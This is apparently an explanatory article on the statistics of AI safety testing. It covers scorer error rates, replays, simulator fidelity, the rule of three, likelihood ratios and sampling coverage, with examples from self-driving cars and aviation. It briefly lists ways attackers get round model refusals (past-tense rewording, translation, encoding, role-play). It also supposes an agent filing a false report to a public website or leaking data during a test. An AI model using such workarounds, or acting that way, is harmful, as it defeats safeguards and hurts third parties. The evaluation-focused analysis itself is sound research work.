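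The other four scorers were prompts that had GPT-4o judge the reply. One, which required a yes-or-no verdict and stated its criteria, agreed best with the human reader. Another used a scale from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, but counting only 5s, as some papers do, gave 1.3%.

One person assigned the human labels and couldn't check every factual claim in the replies, so some of the "errors" in the table are differences of opinion. One model wrote a fake news story in which pirates demanded a victim's underwear. Two scorers flagged it for violence and two treated it as parody.

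False positives do most damage when real violations are rare. Let $\alpha$ be the true violation rate, $t$ the probability that the scorer flags a real violation, and $f$ the probability that it flags a harmless reply. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected reported rate as

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

If the model never misbehaves, $\alpha = 0$ and the reported rate is $f$. In the data from Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier flagged 6 of the 992 replies that the human reader passed, or 0.6%. At that rate, it would flag about three replies in a 520-prompt test of a model that never misbehaves. OpenAI Moderation would flag about 24. A single flag in such a test is therefore not evidence of a violation until someone reads the reply, which takes a few minutes.

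Scorer errors also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the scorer is right 80% of the time on each. If its mistakes are mostly misses on one system and mostly false alarms on the other, the reported rates are 46% and 60%. In a real case from Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier gave success rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, whereas OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The human reader's rates were close, at 4.2% and 5.0%. The gap from the HarmBench classifier could be chance, since it was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but researchers who used only one of these scorers could have concluded that either model was safer, depending on which scorer they chose.

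A scorer that checks only whether the model complied will also report a violation when the request was harmless. The 160 prompts mentioned above were written for an earlier study to break the usage policies of large AI companies, but one just asks for tips on using adult dating apps. That study reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for prompts about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one prompt in ten in that category. Their own figure of 83% is based on the same 160 prompts, so it probably also includes some replies that broke no policy.

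### The replay

Replaying a run from its recorded start and inputs can expose a corrupted log, a tool that failed halfway or a mix-up of versions. A deterministic system must give the same result, but a random one may not. If a prompt leads to a violation in 5% of replies, there is a 36% chance that 20 replays will show no violation. Failure to reproduce a violation is a reason to re-examine the record, but it doesn't refute a record that is complete and trustworthy.

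Software can behave randomly even when no one intended it to. Fremont and colleagues ran the same simulated test five times and got five different trajectories. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator.

Replays also give a rough estimate of how often the violation occurs, provided the tester excludes the run that prompted them. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 prompts once each, and each has a 1% chance of causing a violation. About ten will cause one, and each of those ten will have an observed violation rate of 100%, so the tester can estimate the true rate only from fresh runs.

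### Numerical error

A simulator can produce a false violation through numerical error alone. For example, the true state of the system $x' = -10x$, started at 1, shrinks smoothly towards zero. Euler's method with a step of 0.25 multiplies the state by $1 - 2.5 = -1.5$ each time, which gives 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.4 and so on, growing in size at every step. If the specification forbids values beyond 2 in either direction, the simulation shows a violation at the second step. Halving the step changes the multiplier to −0.25 and the violation disappears, so repeating a run with a smaller step is an easy way to catch such errors.

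*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic check. In the annual competition, programs search for inputs that make simulated cars, aircraft and other machines break a requirement. The organisers rerun the submitted inputs and check that they lie in the allowed range, that the run breaks the requirement, and that the reported margin agrees with the verdict.

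Some violations reported by one program, FalCAuN, failed this check because the program samples the signal only at intervals. Coarse sampling can hide a violation, as in the earlier logger example, but it can also produce a false one. For example, if two cars must at some point be 15 metres apart, and they reach that distance only between two samples, the program reports a violation that never happened.

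Rounding can also have the opposite effect and make a valid violation fail when it is checked. One requirement in the competition applied only when the throttle angle stayed below 61.2 degrees. Some submitted inputs stayed just below that value, but exporting the file rounded them to exactly 61.2, and the checking program rejected them as out of range. Rounding can also affect a replay. In the system $x' = x^2$ with a limit of 70 and a horizon of 0.32, a run from 2.992 ends at 70.3 and breaks the limit. If the log keeps only two decimals, the replay starts from 2.99 and ends at 69.2, which is within the limit.

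When the competition first validated its results, Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021), in *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*, listed other possible causes of mismatch, including mistakes in translating the requirement into a program's format and different solver settings. They therefore accepted a reported violation if their own rerun came close enough to the limit. For a car that had to stay below a speed of 120, the tolerance was 1.2, so a rerun that peaked at 119 counted as confirmation. This is reasonable for comparing search programs, but to prove a violation, the run must exceed the limit by more than the largest possible numerical error.

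### The simulator

Even a numerically exact run can show a violation that a real car would not commit, if the simulator models the car inaccurately. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping program in three simulators, on the same 70-metre road with three bends. The car left its lane in Donkey and BeamNG but stayed in it in Udacity. Of the failures found by searching with a single simulator, only 47% occurred in all three. When the search used two simulators at once and favoured roads on which they agreed, the share rose to 70%. The paper treats a failure in all three as a true defect of the driving program, which is a sensible working rule but not a proof, because simulators can share a mistake.

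Fast simulators produce many spurious failures. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) compared fast simulators, which give the driving software perfect information about obstacles and simplify the physics, with slower ones that model far more of the physics. The detailed simulators confirmed less than 10% of the failures that the fast ones reported for each of two driving systems. The fast simulators also missed failures. Of a sample of tests that passed in them, 20% failed in the detailed simulator in an emergency-braking scenario and 16% in a motorway scenario. The detailed simulators are also approximations, so some of the confirmed failures may be spurious too.

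Fremont and colleagues used a real car on a test track. They first simulated 1,294 versions of the crossing scenario, 2% of which broke the distance rule. They then ran two of the failing versions four times each on the track. Five of the eight runs broke the rule, and in one the car hit the dummy. The closest distances in the four runs of one version were 2.06, 2.24, 4.02 and 6.19 metres, compared with 2.23 metres in the simulation.

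The clean runs don't show that the simulated failure was spurious, because the track test was not an exact copy of the simulation. An operator started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out, and GPS error could shift the car's starting position. But the simulation alone could not have proved that the real car would fail. The simulated car broke the 2.5-metre rule by 0.27 metres in one version and 0.59 in the other. When Fremont and colleagues re-simulated four of the track runs with the recorded timings, the worst-case gap between the real and simulated trajectories was between 5 and 11, on a scale that counts a metre of displacement the same as a second of delay. The collision with the dummy proves that the real car can hit a pedestrian.

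To prove a violation, a simulator only has to be accurate enough along that one run that the real system would also end up in the unsafe set. For an agent that acts through mock tools, a single inaccuracy could invalidate the result. If the mock email server accepts an address that the real server would reject, the agent's data leak would not happen outside the test.

### Possible or frequent

For a random system, a genuine violation proves that the probability of a violation is above zero. If a language model can pick any token at random, its probability was already above zero before the test, so the useful finding is that the probability is not astronomically small. If one of 520 independent prompts leads to a violation, the standard 95% confidence interval for the violation rate runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 94. An operator might ignore the lowest rate in that range but cancel a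 launch over the highest.

Kaur works out a surprising consequence. Suppose a developer says that a new model has halved the rate of harmful outputs from 1% to 0.5%, and a test of 520 prompts finds one harmful output. This looks like bad news for the developer, but it supports the developer's case. At a rate of 1%, the tester should expect 5.2 harmful outputs, and at 0.5%, 2.6. One is low for both rates, but much lower for 1%. The exact ratio of the probabilities is

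$$\frac{520 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{519}}{520 \times 0.005 \times 0.995^{519}} \approx \frac{0.028}{0.193} \approx \frac{1}{6.8}.$$

The result therefore favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1. A tester who first gave the two rates equal odds should now assign a 13% probability to the higher one. If both rates are low enough, the same single violation can favour the higher rate instead.

| Rates compared | Expected violations in 520 prompts | Rate favoured by one violation |
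|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 5.2 and 2.6 | 0.5%, by 6.8 to 1 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 2.6 and 1.3 | 0.25%, by 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.52 and 0.26 | 0.1%, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.05 and 0.03 | 0.01%, by 1.9 to 1 |

These ratios assume that the prompts are independent, the rate stays constant throughout the test, and the scorer makes no mistakes. They don't apply to a violation found by deliberate search.

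Whether the model can produce the harmful output at all is a separate question. If the test procedure has a probability $\varepsilon$ of reporting a reproduced violation from a model that cannot produce one, Kaur puts the evidence for capability at $1/\varepsilon$ to 1, or 100 to 1 for $\varepsilon = 1\%$. This is an upper bound, because it assumes that the procedure would always succeed against a capable model. Kaur warns against comparing this number with the ratios in the table, because they concern different questions. The one harmful output in 520 shows that the model can do harm, but it is also evidence that the model does so less often than the tester feared.

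Published success rates often obscure this distinction. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the 31% figure, the study drew one reply per prompt. For the 89% figure, it drew 392 replies per prompt across 49 settings and scored only the most harmful-looking one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The 89% therefore measures roughly how many prompts can work at all, while the 31% measures how often a prompt works on a single try.

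Drawing more replies also makes a false alarm more likely. If the scorer wrongly flags 0.6% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 392 harmless replies is about 91%.

Even a careful report can leave the frequency of violations unclear. In the Claude 2 test mentioned earlier, which sampled five replies per prompt, Anthropic reported harmful replies to four of 328 prompts, according to Kaur. If one harmful reply was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 replies were harmful. The published figures can therefore only put the harmful share of replies, the rate that matters to users, between 0.24% and 1.2%.

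### Retesting after a repair

After repairing a fault, engineers naturally replay the run that exposed it. A clean replay shows that this run no longer fails. In the system $x' = x^2$ with a limit of 70, every start above about 2.991 leads to a violation. Suppose a test finds the run from 2.995, and the engineers make the system refuse any start within 0.001 of that value. The replay is clean, but about three quarters of the violating starts still lead to a violation.

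Similarly, a model that has learned to refuse one wording of a request may still comply with another. Kaur notes that attackers get around such refusals by rephrasing the request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or framing it as a role-play.

One scenario can also fail for several reasons. In the track tests, the car hit the pedestrian dummy because Apollo failed to detect it for at least a second. In the next run of the same version, Apollo detected the dummy but wavered between yielding and overtaking, and the car again came too close. Better detection would have prevented the collision but would not have fixed the planning fault.

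If the violation was random, the replay takes many runs. For a prompt that failed in 20% of replies before the repair, one clean reply is almost no evidence that the repair worked. If the repair had done nothing, there would be only a 4% chance of fourteen clean replies in a row.

Engineers can choose tests around a failure the way Fremont and colleagues chose their track tests. They plotted the simulated runs by how close the car came to the pedestrian, then picked tests from the cluster of failures, from safe runs near that cluster, and from regions where all the neighbouring runs were safe. On the track, the car broke the rule in 5 of 8 runs from the failing group, 1 of 10 from the borderline group and none of 5 from the safest. The borderline violation was a near miss at 1.94 metres, whereas the simulated car had stayed 5.85 metres away in the same test. After a repair, borderline cases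 like these should get the most new runs, because a small change in timing can turn them into failures.

For a language model, the neighbours of a failed prompt are rewordings, translations and other requests for the same harmful content. The tester should write these before the repair and keep some of them from the engineers, who might otherwise train the model on the prompts used to retest it. The retest should also include harmless requests on the same subject, since a model can pass all the other tests by refusing to discuss the subject.

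## When no run shows a violation

If a prompt failed in 20% of replies, fourteen replies in a row without a failure would be unlikely, so a tester who sees them has reason to think the rate is lower. The same reasoning puts an upper limit on the violation rate after any test of $N$ trials with no recorded violation. The limit falls as $N$ grows but never reaches zero.

### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the violation rate, the probability that one trial drawn from the test's sampling law ends in a violation. Suppose the trials are independent, $p$ is constant, and the scorer makes no mistakes.

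1. One trial is clean with probability $1-p$, so all $N$ are clean with probability $(1-p)^N$.
2. This probability falls as $p$ rises. The tester rejects every value of $p$ that would make a clean result less than 5% likely and keeps those with $(1-p)^N \ge 0.05$.
3. Solving for $p$ gives $p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$.
4. Since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$, the right-hand side is about $3/N$ when $N$ is large.

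Kaur traces this bound to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, and doctors know it as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who read of a zero complication rate or have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. They state the rule for samples of more than 30 patients. With 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%, but with ten they give 30% and 26%.

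If a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, shows no violations, the limit on the violation rate is 0.57%, or one in 174 trials. A service with that rate would produce about 5,700 violations per million uses if its users' prompts followed the same distribution as the test's.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate is above 0.57%, fewer than one in twenty such tests will find no violations. This doesn't give the rate a 95% probability of being below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. A tester who wants 99% confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6, which raises the limit for 520 prompts to 0.88%. Some programs print 0.71% for the same data because they compute a two-sided 95% interval, which reserves half of the 5% for a lower limit.

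The bound can be checked against the system $x' = x^2$ with a limit of 70, where about 0.43% of starts are known to violate the limit. A test of 100 runs finds no violation 65% of the time, and the tester then correctly concludes that the rate is below 3%. A test of 1,000 runs finds no violation only 1.4% of the time, but the tester then falsely concludes that the rate is below 0.3%. At this rate, a tester would need 700 runs for a 95% chance of finding a violation.

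### Clean trials for a million uses

Operators usually care about a whole deployment. Suppose an operator expects a million uses and wants at most a 5% chance that any of them ends in a violation. The rate must then satisfy

$$1 - (1-p)^{1{,}000{,}000} \le 0.05,$$

so it can be at most about 5.1 in 100 million. To establish that limit at 95% confidence, the tester needs about 58 million clean trials, or 60 million if both steps use round numbers. The ratio is the same for any deployment, so the test must always be about 58 times as long as the period of use it has to cover.

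A million trials without a violation are far too few. They only put an upper limit of three in a million on the violation rate, and at that rate the next million uses would have a 95% chance of including at least one violation.

The test is also hard to pass. A system with a violation rate of exactly 5.1 in 100 million meets the operator's target, but has a 95% chance of at least one violation in 58 million trials. The rate would have to be about 58 times lower, near one in a billion, for a 95% chance of no violations.

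A tester can run many copies of a language model at once, so 58 million trials are expensive but possible. Checking the verdicts may be harder. The HarmBench classifier discussed earlier flagged 0.6% of harmless replies, and at that rate it would raise about 350,000 false alarms. Reading them at a minute each would take nearly 6,000 hours. Some statistical methods extrapolate to rates below $3/N$, but they need further assumptions.

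### Aircraft software

Aviation engineers met this limit decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers flight software that must have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours. An engineer testing one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if testing 10,000 copies at once. Showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the requirement would take about three times as long, with no failures during the test.

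Engineers hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models, which extrapolate the drop in failure rate as bugs are found and removed. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.00077 after six. The trend implied that the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

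Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why debugging slows down in this way. Testing finds frequent faults first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and removes less risk. After a command-and-control system they studied had failed 40 times, its total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

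A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that engineers can gain confidence in a repair only by running the repaired software for a long time without failure.

Critical aircraft systems can need a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

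Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives an input only once a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops to 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight control handles at least ten inputs per second and a tester can't slow it down. A chatbot is closer to the exception, since each use is a separate conversation that a tester can run in advance.

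### Driving miles

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars, with miles instead of hours. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to support various claims about how their death rate compares with this one. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

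| Claim about the death rate, at 95% confidence | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Known to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 5 billion | 225 years |

Driving 5 billion miles would give only a 50% chance of demonstrating a 20% improvement on the human death rate. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one are enough to show an injury rate no higher than that of human drivers.

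By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles in five US cities without a human behind the wheel, almost exactly the distance in the table's first row. If those miles had included no deaths, the 95% limit would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the benchmark.

Waymo's headline figures give 55 fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. That implies about three crashes instead of 58, a gap too large for chance to plausibly explain. For fatal crashes alone, the 95% upper confidence limit is 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of the three was fatal, 1.7 if one was, and 2.9 if all three were. None of these limits is below the human rate of 1.09, so the cars haven't yet driven far enough to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do.

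This comparison is rough. Kalra and Paddock's figure covers all US roads, while Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas and advises against using a national average. The miles were also driven on successive software releases, so the limit applies to the mix of releases.

One fatal crash in the record raises the distance needed to establish a rate of 1.09 at 95% confidence from 275 million miles to 435 million. The tester therefore has to decide in advance which deaths count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports an August crash in Dallas, but Waymo's figures don't cover that date or place. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so a similar crash within the data could end a death-free record even if the Waymo did nothing wrong. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed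 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that a striking number involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

### How far a clean result shifts belief

No number of trials without a violation can show that $p$ is zero. If the true rate is $0.01/N$, a test of $N$ trials finds no violation 99% of the time, so the tester can almost never distinguish that rate from zero.

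A violation can be possible even when the violation rate is zero. Suppose the specification for $x' = x^2$ forbids only values of 75 or more. Only the run that starts at exactly 3 violates it. A uniform draw from $[1, 3]$ has zero probability of landing on exactly 3, so the violation rate is zero.

A clean result is therefore inconclusive about what is possible, but it is still evidence about how often violations happen. To measure its strength, compare a higher rate $p$ with a lower one $rp$, where $r$ is between 0 and 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one:

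$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^N \approx e^{-Np(1-r)} \quad \text{for small } p.$$

If 520 prompts produce no violations, the result favours a violation rate of 0.5% over 1% by 13.7 to 1. It favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1, and 0.005% over 0.01% by 1.03 to 1. The result provides almost no information about the rarest violations because they would probably not have appeared in 520 prompts anyway.

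Kaur solves the formula for the number of clean trials a tester needs. The second row of the table gives the number of trials that makes a clean result less than 5% likely. Every other row compares a rate with half that rate.

| Aim | Rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds by 2 to 1 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Less than a 5% chance of missing every violation | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
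| Shift the odds by 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Shift the odds by 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur, who works at the security firm APIsec, describes the mathematics as elementary, and anyone can reproduce the table with a calculator. Kaur's conclusions are more disputable. Kaur argues that safety benchmarks are informative about common failures, contrary to critics who dismiss them as worthless, since AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough to shift the odds by 10 to 1 when the rate in question is 1%. But if nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials, no clean result can shift the odds by even 2 to 1 once the rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends that the field look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

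The position of that boundary depends on the assumed number of trials. Running the 58 million trials of the earlier example would lower it to about 2.4 in 100 million but not eliminate it, and each further tenfold reduction in the rate would require ten times as many trials.

### A clean sheet against one violation

Kaur also calculates when a clean sheet and a single violation carry equal weight. Write $x = Np(1-r)$. A clean result multiplies the odds on the higher rate by about $e^{-x}$, and a result with exactly one violation multiplies them by about $e^{-x}/r$. The two shifts are equally strong, in opposite directions, when

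$$x = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{r}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p = \frac{\ln(1/r)}{2N(1-r)}.$$

When 520 prompts are used to compare a violation rate with half that rate, the crossing rate, at which finding no violations and finding exactly one are equally strong evidence, is 0.13%. At that rate, finding none favours the lower rate by 1.4 to 1, and finding one favours the higher rate by the same factor. Finding none is the stronger evidence above the crossing rate, and finding one is stronger below it. With 100,000 trials, the crossing rate falls to about 7 in a million.

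Kaur's statement that finding no violations outweighs a reproduced failure above this rate is easy to misread. When the rates compared are 1% and 0.5%, a single violation in 520 prompts also favors the lower rate, as shown earlier, though less strongly than no violations would. Finding no violations outweighs a violation that counts against the model only when the higher rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

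The crossing rate also exists only because both hypotheses allow some violations. If a developer claims the model never violates the rule, then $r = 0$, and one genuine violation refutes the claim, however many other trials are clean.

### Starting odds

The likelihood ratio determines how much a tester should change their odds, so the result depends on the odds they started with. A tester who considers rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely should, after 520 clean prompts, assign a probability of 7% to the 1% rate. A tester who started at 10 to 1 in favour of the 1% rate should still assign it 42%.

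Kaur applies this to a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should approve the release only if, after testing, the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, this takes 915 clean prompts if an unsafe model has a violation rate of 1% and a safe one 0.5%, and 92,097 if the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%. But if the regulator already believes by 99 to 1 that the model is safe, two clean prompts are enough in the first case. Most of the argument for release then comes from the initial belief, which needs its own justification.

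Real prior beliefs cover a whole range of rates. Littlewood and Strigini assume that a program fails at an unknown constant rate per hour, and they describe the observer's prior belief about this rate with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of a further $t$ hours without one is

$$\left(\frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}\right)^a.$$

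For an observer who starts in a particular kind of complete ignorance, a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing has probability $t_0/(t_0+t)$ of running for another $t$ hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the probability of another 1,000 is 1/2, and the probability of another million is about 1 in 1,000.

Under this formula, the operator's million uses require 19 million clean trials instead of 58 million. Littlewood and Strigini note that the Bayesian and classical methods generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior belief is extremely strong.

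An observer with a strong prior learns little from a short test. If $a = 1$, the parameter $b$ acts as the number of clean hours the observer credits to the program before testing. If the required median time to failure is a million hours and only 1,000 hours of testing are possible, the observer must start with a median of 999,000 hours to meet the requirement after a clean test. The test then contributes only 0.1% of the required median.

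No neutral prior avoids this problem. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that different priors meant to express ignorance can produce conflicting results. After 520 clean trials, a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives a 95% upper limit of 0.57%, while Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, gives 0.37%. Before any testing, the first prior assigns a 10% chance to the model misbehaving in more than nine trials out of ten, which few people would believe of a commercial chatbot. Winkler and colleagues recommend using whatever real information is available and reporting the full range of resulting beliefs. They prefer candid estimates to cautious ones, because a deliberately pessimistic number can mislead when someone uses it in a later calculation.

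*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes a similar criticism of the rule of three, which becomes more pessimistic when an analyst combines several bounds. Suppose an agent relies on ten components, each of which passed 520 independent trials, and a run fails if any component does. Adding the ten 95% upper limits on their failure rates gives 5.7%. But if the ten rates added up to 5.7%, the chance of all ten passing every trial would be about one in ten trillion. The correct 95% limit on the total is about 0.58%, almost the same as for a single component.

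The same article warns against mixing methods in a comparison. Suppose model A had no violations in 100 trials and model B had 20 in 1,000. A's upper limit is 3% and B's observed rate is 2%, so a buyer who compares these two numbers will choose B, even though only B had any violations. B's upper limit is 2.9%, about the same as A's. A's limit is that high despite its clean record because it was tested in fewer trials.

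### What counts as one trial

The bound depends on the number of independent trials, which may be much smaller than the number of prompts. Benchmark writers often produce many variations of a few templates. If a model refuses one variation, it will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds little evidence.

The intra-cluster correlation $\rho$ measures how similar the results are for prompts from the same template. It is 0 if those prompts behave independently and 1 if they always give the same result. With $m$ prompts per template, the design effect is $1 + (m-1)\rho$, and the effective number of trials is the total number of prompts $N$ divided by the design effect. For 500 prompts in 20 groups of 25, with $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective number of trials is 147. The upper limit on the violation rate therefore rises from 0.6% to about 2%.

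Kaur cautions that this is only a first approximation, because the design effect was designed to correct the variance of an average, not to calculate the probability of seeing zero violations. A beta-binomial model calculates that probability directly by giving each template its own violation rate, and its limit for the same 500 prompts is 1.2%. If $\rho$ were 1, the test would be equivalent to 20 trials, and the limit would be 14%.

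Kaur asks testers to estimate $\rho$ from the run or to state an upper bound for it. Testers can't estimate $\rho$ from a run with no violations, because every prompt gave the same result. They have to take the value from an earlier model that did fail, or show the limit for several values of $\rho$.

Drawing several replies to each prompt creates the same problem. The Claude 2 test described earlier used 328 prompts with five replies each, and one prompt disrupted the model in about half of its replies. If a test of this design had found no violations, treating the 1,640 replies as independent would give a limit of 0.18% per reply. But if every bad prompt fails half the time, as that one did, five replies have a 97% chance of exposing it, so the test is mainly a sample of 328 prompts. The limit is then 0.94% for the share of bad prompts and 0.47% for the share of bad replies, which is over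 two and a half times the 0.18% limit.

In the actual test, Anthropic flagged four prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of bad prompts.

When a human expert attacks a model, each message depends on the previous replies, so Kaur counts a campaign of a hundred messages as one trial. For a second trial, the tester must start again with a different expert or a new random seed and use nothing from the first. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, the next campaign's success rate could still be as high as 95% after one failed campaign, and as high as 45% after five.

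A failed campaign can still be strong evidence of safety if the campaign succeeds much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a failure is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. That is about as strong as the evidence from 4,400 clean prompts when comparing violation rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model.

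### Violations that the scorer misses

A clean record may contain violations that nobody noticed. If the scorer detects a fraction $t$ of real violations, the rate of recorded violations is $tp$. The rule of three limits this recorded rate, so the limit on the true rate is

$$p \le \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/N}}{t} \approx \frac{3}{tN}.$$

In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier caught 27 of 48 successful attacks, or 56%. If it flags no violations in 520 trials, the upper limit on the violation rate is 1.0%, instead of the 0.57% that would apply if it caught every violation. OpenAI Moderation caught 13 of the 48, which raises the limit to 2.1%. These detection rates are uncertain. The 95% interval for the HarmBench classifier goes down to about 41%, which would give a limit of 1.4%, and the classifier may do better or worse on other models and attacks.

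An agent's violation may be discovered only long after the test. Suppose an agent submits a false report to a public website during a test of 520 runs, and the site's owner complains weeks later. Anyone who counts violations before the complaint will find none. Counting the false report as a violation raises the 95% limit from 0.57% to 0.91%.

Such errors matter more as testing gets faster. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier argument and observe that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence was therefore limited more by other doubts, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results were completely trustworthy.

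More trials can't remove this doubt. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the scorer can't detect a certain kind of violation. The probability of a clean result is then at least 1%, however often the model commits that violation. So even an unlimited number of clean trials can raise the odds that the model is safe by a factor of at most 100.

To reduce the doubt, the tester can insert known violations into the transcripts and count how many the scorer catches. The rule of three applies here too. If the scorer catches all of 50 independent examples, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 5.8%, provided the examples resemble the violations the model would commit. The scorer could still miss every violation of a kind that no one thought to insert.

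## How many runs it takes to cover a reachable set

If no run violates the safety condition, the tester can bound the probability of a violation under the sampling law, but can't infer how much of the reachable set the runs have covered. Coverage can be measured by probability or by distance. Good probability coverage means that the next run will very likely end in a region the tester already knows about. Distance coverage is good when every reachable point, however unlikely, is close to a sampled one. A few thousand runs can give good probability coverage of a complicated system, but the number needed for good distance coverage can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

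### A thin spike

Suppose the endpoints of a system's runs fill a square one metre wide, plus a triangular spike sticking out from one side. The spike is a metre long and two millimetres wide at its base, so it makes up about 0.1% of the total area. The sampling law spreads the endpoints evenly over the shape.

A tester who reports only the square has high probability coverage, since 99.9% of future runs will end inside it. But the spike extends a metre beyond the square, which is itself a metre wide. If a wall crosses the spike 90 centimetres from the square, the system can hit it. Only about one run in 100,000 ends in the last 10 centimetres of the spike, so the tester would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a collision.

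Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* that to rule out such spikes, a tester must know a minimum probability, above zero, for every neighbourhood of a given size around a reachable point. Without that minimum, an estimate could leave out a whole neighbourhood and still miss almost no probability, so a guarantee about probability would not imply one about distance.

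### Covering most of the probability

Guarantees of probability coverage usually allow for two kinds of error. The estimate may miss up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability, and there is a chance $\delta$ that an unlucky set of runs makes it miss more. Computer scientists call such guarantees probably approximately correct, or PAC.

In the simplest example, the tester carries out $N$ independent runs and finds the smallest $d$-dimensional box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains every endpoint.

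1. The box has $2d$ faces. For each face, mark off the outermost slab of the distribution in that direction, chosen so that it has probability $\varepsilon/2d$.
2. If every slab contains at least one endpoint, the box extends into every slab, and the region outside the box has probability at most $\varepsilon$.
3. A given slab stays empty with probability $(1-\varepsilon/2d)^N$. The chance that at least one of the $2d$ slabs stays empty is at most $2d$ times as large.
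4. This is at most $\delta$ if

$$N \ge \frac{2d}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}.$$

Cheng and colleagues restate this theorem from a 2019 paper by Devonport and Arcak. The number of runs it requires grows only slightly faster than the dimension. To miss at most 1% of the probability with 95% confidence, a tester needs 1,753 runs in two dimensions and 14,818 in twelve.

The box can include unreachable points and miss reachable ones. In the spike example, one endpoint halfway along the spike stretches the box half a metre beyond the square. Almost all of the added area is unreachable, and the tip of the spike is still outside the box.

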